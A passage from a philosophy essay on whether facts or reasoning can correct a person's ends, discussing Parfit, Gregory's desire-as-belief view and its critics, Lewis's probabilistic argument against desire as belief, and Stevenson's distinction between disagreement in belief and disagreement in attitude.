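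Some cases are harder to classify. A student may want to be a doctor for its own sake, spend a week on a ward and lose interest. The week may have corrected the student's picture of a doctor's life. But if the student wanted the life they had pictured, they may still want it as much as ever and have learned only that being a doctor wouldn't provide it. If the picture was accurate and the week left the student tired and discouraged, there was nothing to correct. Facts could correct an end itself only if someone could understand what they want and still be mistaken to want it.

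Derek Parfit thought he had described such a person. This man cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain next Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he will mind the agony as much as anyone. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, but Parfit thought his preference was irrational because the day of the week is no reason to prefer the worse pain.

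Hubin replies that the man cannot give a reason for his pattern of concern, but other people cannot give one for hating pain either. Each attitude is arbitrary by the other's standards. Parfit would have to show that reason itself requires everyone to adopt a standard that excludes the man's. Hubin makes a similar reply to Richard Norman, who thought it unintelligible to want a saucer of mud for no further reason. We may not understand a woman who wants one, but it does not follow that she has no reason to get one.

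Hubin is right that nobody can justify hating pain by pointing to a further desire. But Parfit can answer that the way pain feels justifies hating it. The man knows that agony on Tuesday will feel as bad as agony on any other day, and he ignores this. Hubin can ask why that fact should matter to someone who does not care about it, and the same question divides the two sides over Alan. The case does show that information need not change what someone cares about, because the man already has all the information that Parfit thinks should move him.

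### Desires as beliefs about reasons

The Humean argument assumes that a desire does not represent how things are. Alex Gregory denies this in *Desire as Belief* (2021), arguing that to want something is to believe that one has a reason to bring it about. Such a belief is true or false, but it also disposes people to act. If Gregory is right, an end can be mistaken, and people can acquire or lose an end by reasoning about whether they have a reason to bring it about.

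Gregory's main argument combines two claims that many philosophers accept. One is that only desires, together with means-end beliefs, motivate people, and the other is that people's beliefs about their own reasons can motivate them. He concludes that if both are true, those beliefs are desires. He also argues that his view explains why it is rational to act on a desire. A mere disposition to turn on radios does not make it rational to turn them on, but a belief that one has a reason to do so would.

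Milona's review of the book questions the claim that only desires motivate people. In one example, Kunal is tired and does not much want to help at a soup kitchen, but goes because he thinks he has most reason to. He seems to act on this belief despite what he wants. Gregory can say that Kunal does want to go, in a broad sense of "want", but Milona doubts that this is the sense that matters for Gregory's argument.

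In *Are Desires Beliefs about Normative Reasons?*, Archer describes a psychopath called Sam who enjoys torturing animals. An ethics course convinces Sam that he has a reason to stop, but he still doesn't want to. Gregory allows that a desire may fail to motivate someone, as in depression, so he could say that Sam has a desire to stop that doesn't motivate him. Archer replies that this gives us no reason to think Sam has the desire. This seems right, because if a desire to stop need not affect what Sam does or feels, saying he has one adds little to saying he believes he has a reason to stop.

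Archer also considers a person who is briefly tempted to sabotage a colleague's project, though they believe they have no reason at all to do it. On Gregory's view, the temptation is a belief that they do have a reason, so the person has contradictory beliefs. But people are not irrational merely because they feel tempted. Gregory can reply that people often hold conflicting beliefs without noticing. This reply is less convincing when someone is fully aware of the conflict, like Milona's thirsty worker who longs to drink red paint because it looks like a strawberry smoothie, despite knowing it would taste awful.

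Another test of Gregory's view is how readily desires respond to evidence. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, considers someone who wants a coffee, realises that it would be their third before noon and would make them sick, and loses the desire. The desire seems to respond to evidence as a belief would. But McCormack points out that people do not usually expect desires to change as readily as beliefs, though beliefs can be stubborn too. It would be odd to expect so much less of desires if they were beliefs about reasons.

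The coffee example is also weak evidence about ends, because the drinker wants to enjoy the coffee and not feel sick, and learns only that another cup would not be enjoyable. Gregory has a better argument. He says that some desires, such as many people's desire for health, are not definitely ends or definitely means until the person thinks about them. If reasoning can settle which they are, he sees no good reason to deny that it can also change ends. But reasoning may only reveal what a person already wanted. A woman who concludes that she wants health only so that she can climb mountains may have wanted it only for that reason all along.

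McCormack prefers to compare desire with perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to people who know they are equal. Similarly, a third coffee can still seem attractive to someone who knows it will make them ill. But facts can sometimes change how things look. McCormack imagines Giulia in a eucalyptus forest, where young trees have round leaves and mature ones have long leaves. She sees two species until her friend Valentina explains that the leaves change as the trees age, and then she sees young and old trees of one species. Facts might likewise change what seems good to someone, without that person inferring anything about what is good.

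McCormack's account is a believable explanation of how Thayne's friend might have come to care about gay people. Learning about their lives could have changed how their treatment looked to him. But Giulia's new way of seeing the trees is a correction because there is only one species. The friend's new concern is a correction in the same sense only if there is a truth about how much gay people's interests matter. Humeans who deny that there is such a truth can accept McCormack's account and say that learning about gay people's lives caused the friend's new concern without correcting a mistake.

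### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

David Lewis tried to show that desires cannot match beliefs about what is good, even in perfectly rational people. In *Desire as belief* (1999), first published in 1988, he describes a philosophy department choosing between Neiss, an affable old friend, and Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. A member of the department votes for Meane, believing that this would be for the best. Lewis argues that a desire still motivates this vote, not the belief alone. The voter has a "warm" desire to work with Neiss but also a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate. Kunal may have a cold desire to help at the soup kitchen.

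Lewis argued against the thesis that a rational person wants something exactly as much as they are confident that it would be good. The simplest version of his argument comes from *Desire as belief II*, first published in 1996. Let A be the claim that Meane gets the job, and G the claim that this would be good. Let desires range from 0 to 1, like probabilities.

1. According to the thesis, the strength of the desire for A equals the probability of G.
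2. Learning that A is true does not change how much a person wants A.
3. After the person learns A, the thesis still holds, so the desire for A now equals the probability of G given A.
4. So the probability of G must always equal the probability of G given A.
5. But ordinary evidence can make these two probabilities differ.

For example, suppose the voter thinks all four combinations of A and G are equally likely. A reliable colleague then tells the voter that at least one of A and G is true.

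| | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane gets the job, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane does not get the job, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane does not get the job, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| Probability that it would be good | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Probability that it would be good, given that Meane gets the job | 1/2 | 1/2 |

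The thesis implies that, after the news, the voter should want Meane to get the job with a strength of 2/3. But if the voter then learned that Meane had got it, the strength would have to be 1/2, even though by step 2 learning this should make no difference. Lewis concluded that a rational person who revises beliefs in the standard way cannot always satisfy the thesis.

Bradley and Stefánsson reject step 2. In the version of decision theory that Lewis used, the desirability of a claim measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. Once a person is certain of a claim, its truth is no longer news, so its desirability falls to that of a claim they knew to be true all along. This is a good objection to Lewis's proof, but this sense of "desire" is not quite the ordinary one. A father who learns that his child is doing well still wants the child to do well, even though it is no longer news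 to him.

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, accepts step 2 but disputes the example. Lewis treats A and G as claims whose probabilities can vary independently. Campbell argues that if the thesis is true, the probability of G is the probability that something good happens given A. The two figures in the last rows of the table would then always be the same. Campbell acknowledges that some of Lewis's earlier work casts doubt on whether any claim's probability could match a conditional probability in this way, though philosophers dispute that work too.

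Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that Lewis also assumes that G stays the same claim when the voter's beliefs change. If what counts as good depends partly on a person's state of mind, learning something may change which claim the voter has to be confident in, and the match can still hold. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy. Hájek and Pettit answer that several established theories of what is good or right already include this kind of dependence. But the reply is less helpful to anyone who wants facts to correct Alan, because if what is good depends on his state of mind, his indifference may help determine what he ought to believe is good.

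Lewis's argument also counts against looser versions of the thesis, which say that the strength of a desire need only be close to, or proportional to, the person's confidence that the thing would be good. This is because, as Hájek and Pettit note, the gaps Lewis describes can be large and can go in either direction. Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that facts never justify an end. Nor does it refute Chappell, who claims only that certain beliefs commit a person to having some desire.

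### Disagreements that evidence can settle

The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. People disagree in belief when they hold incompatible views about the facts, and in attitude when they want incompatible things. Many practical disputes involve both, because people who share an end often want incompatible means to it.

Suppose two sisters disagree about whether their elderly father should have an operation. Anna wants him to have it because she thinks it would give him two more good years. Beth opposes it because she thinks it would probably kill him. Their desires about the operation conflict, but they share the same end, which is for him to live well for as long as possible. If the surgeon's records show that nearly all patients his age recover, Beth may change her mind about the operation without changing her end.

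Now suppose the sisters agree about the facts. The operation would give their father two more years, but he would spend them in a nursing home. Anna cares most about how long he lives and Beth about his independence. More accurate survival figures will not settle this dispute, because the sisters already agree on them, but a visit to the nursing home might. If Anna had imagined somewhere much worse or much better, the visit would correct a belief. If she had imagined it accurately and the smell of the corridor upset her, she might change her mind without having been wrong about anything.

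Another fact that could still matter is their father's view of the operation. If he has a firm view, and both sisters want to respect it more than they want their own way, they share an end after all and can settle the dispute by asking him. If they do not share an end, they may have to compromise, or one may try to change what the other cares about.

People can also agree about what to do while disagreeing about the facts. A third sister might support the operation because she expects it to fail and wants her inheritance sooner. The surgeon's records would give her a reason to oppose the operation, but they would not make her care about her father.

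It can be hard to tell which kind of disagreement people have, because they seldom say what they want as ends and may not know. One way to find out is to ask each of them what evidence would change their mind. If Beth says she would support the operation if nine out of ten patients recovered, the sisters know what to look up. If she says no result would change her mind, she may want something as an end that Anna does not, or she may be stubborn about the facts.
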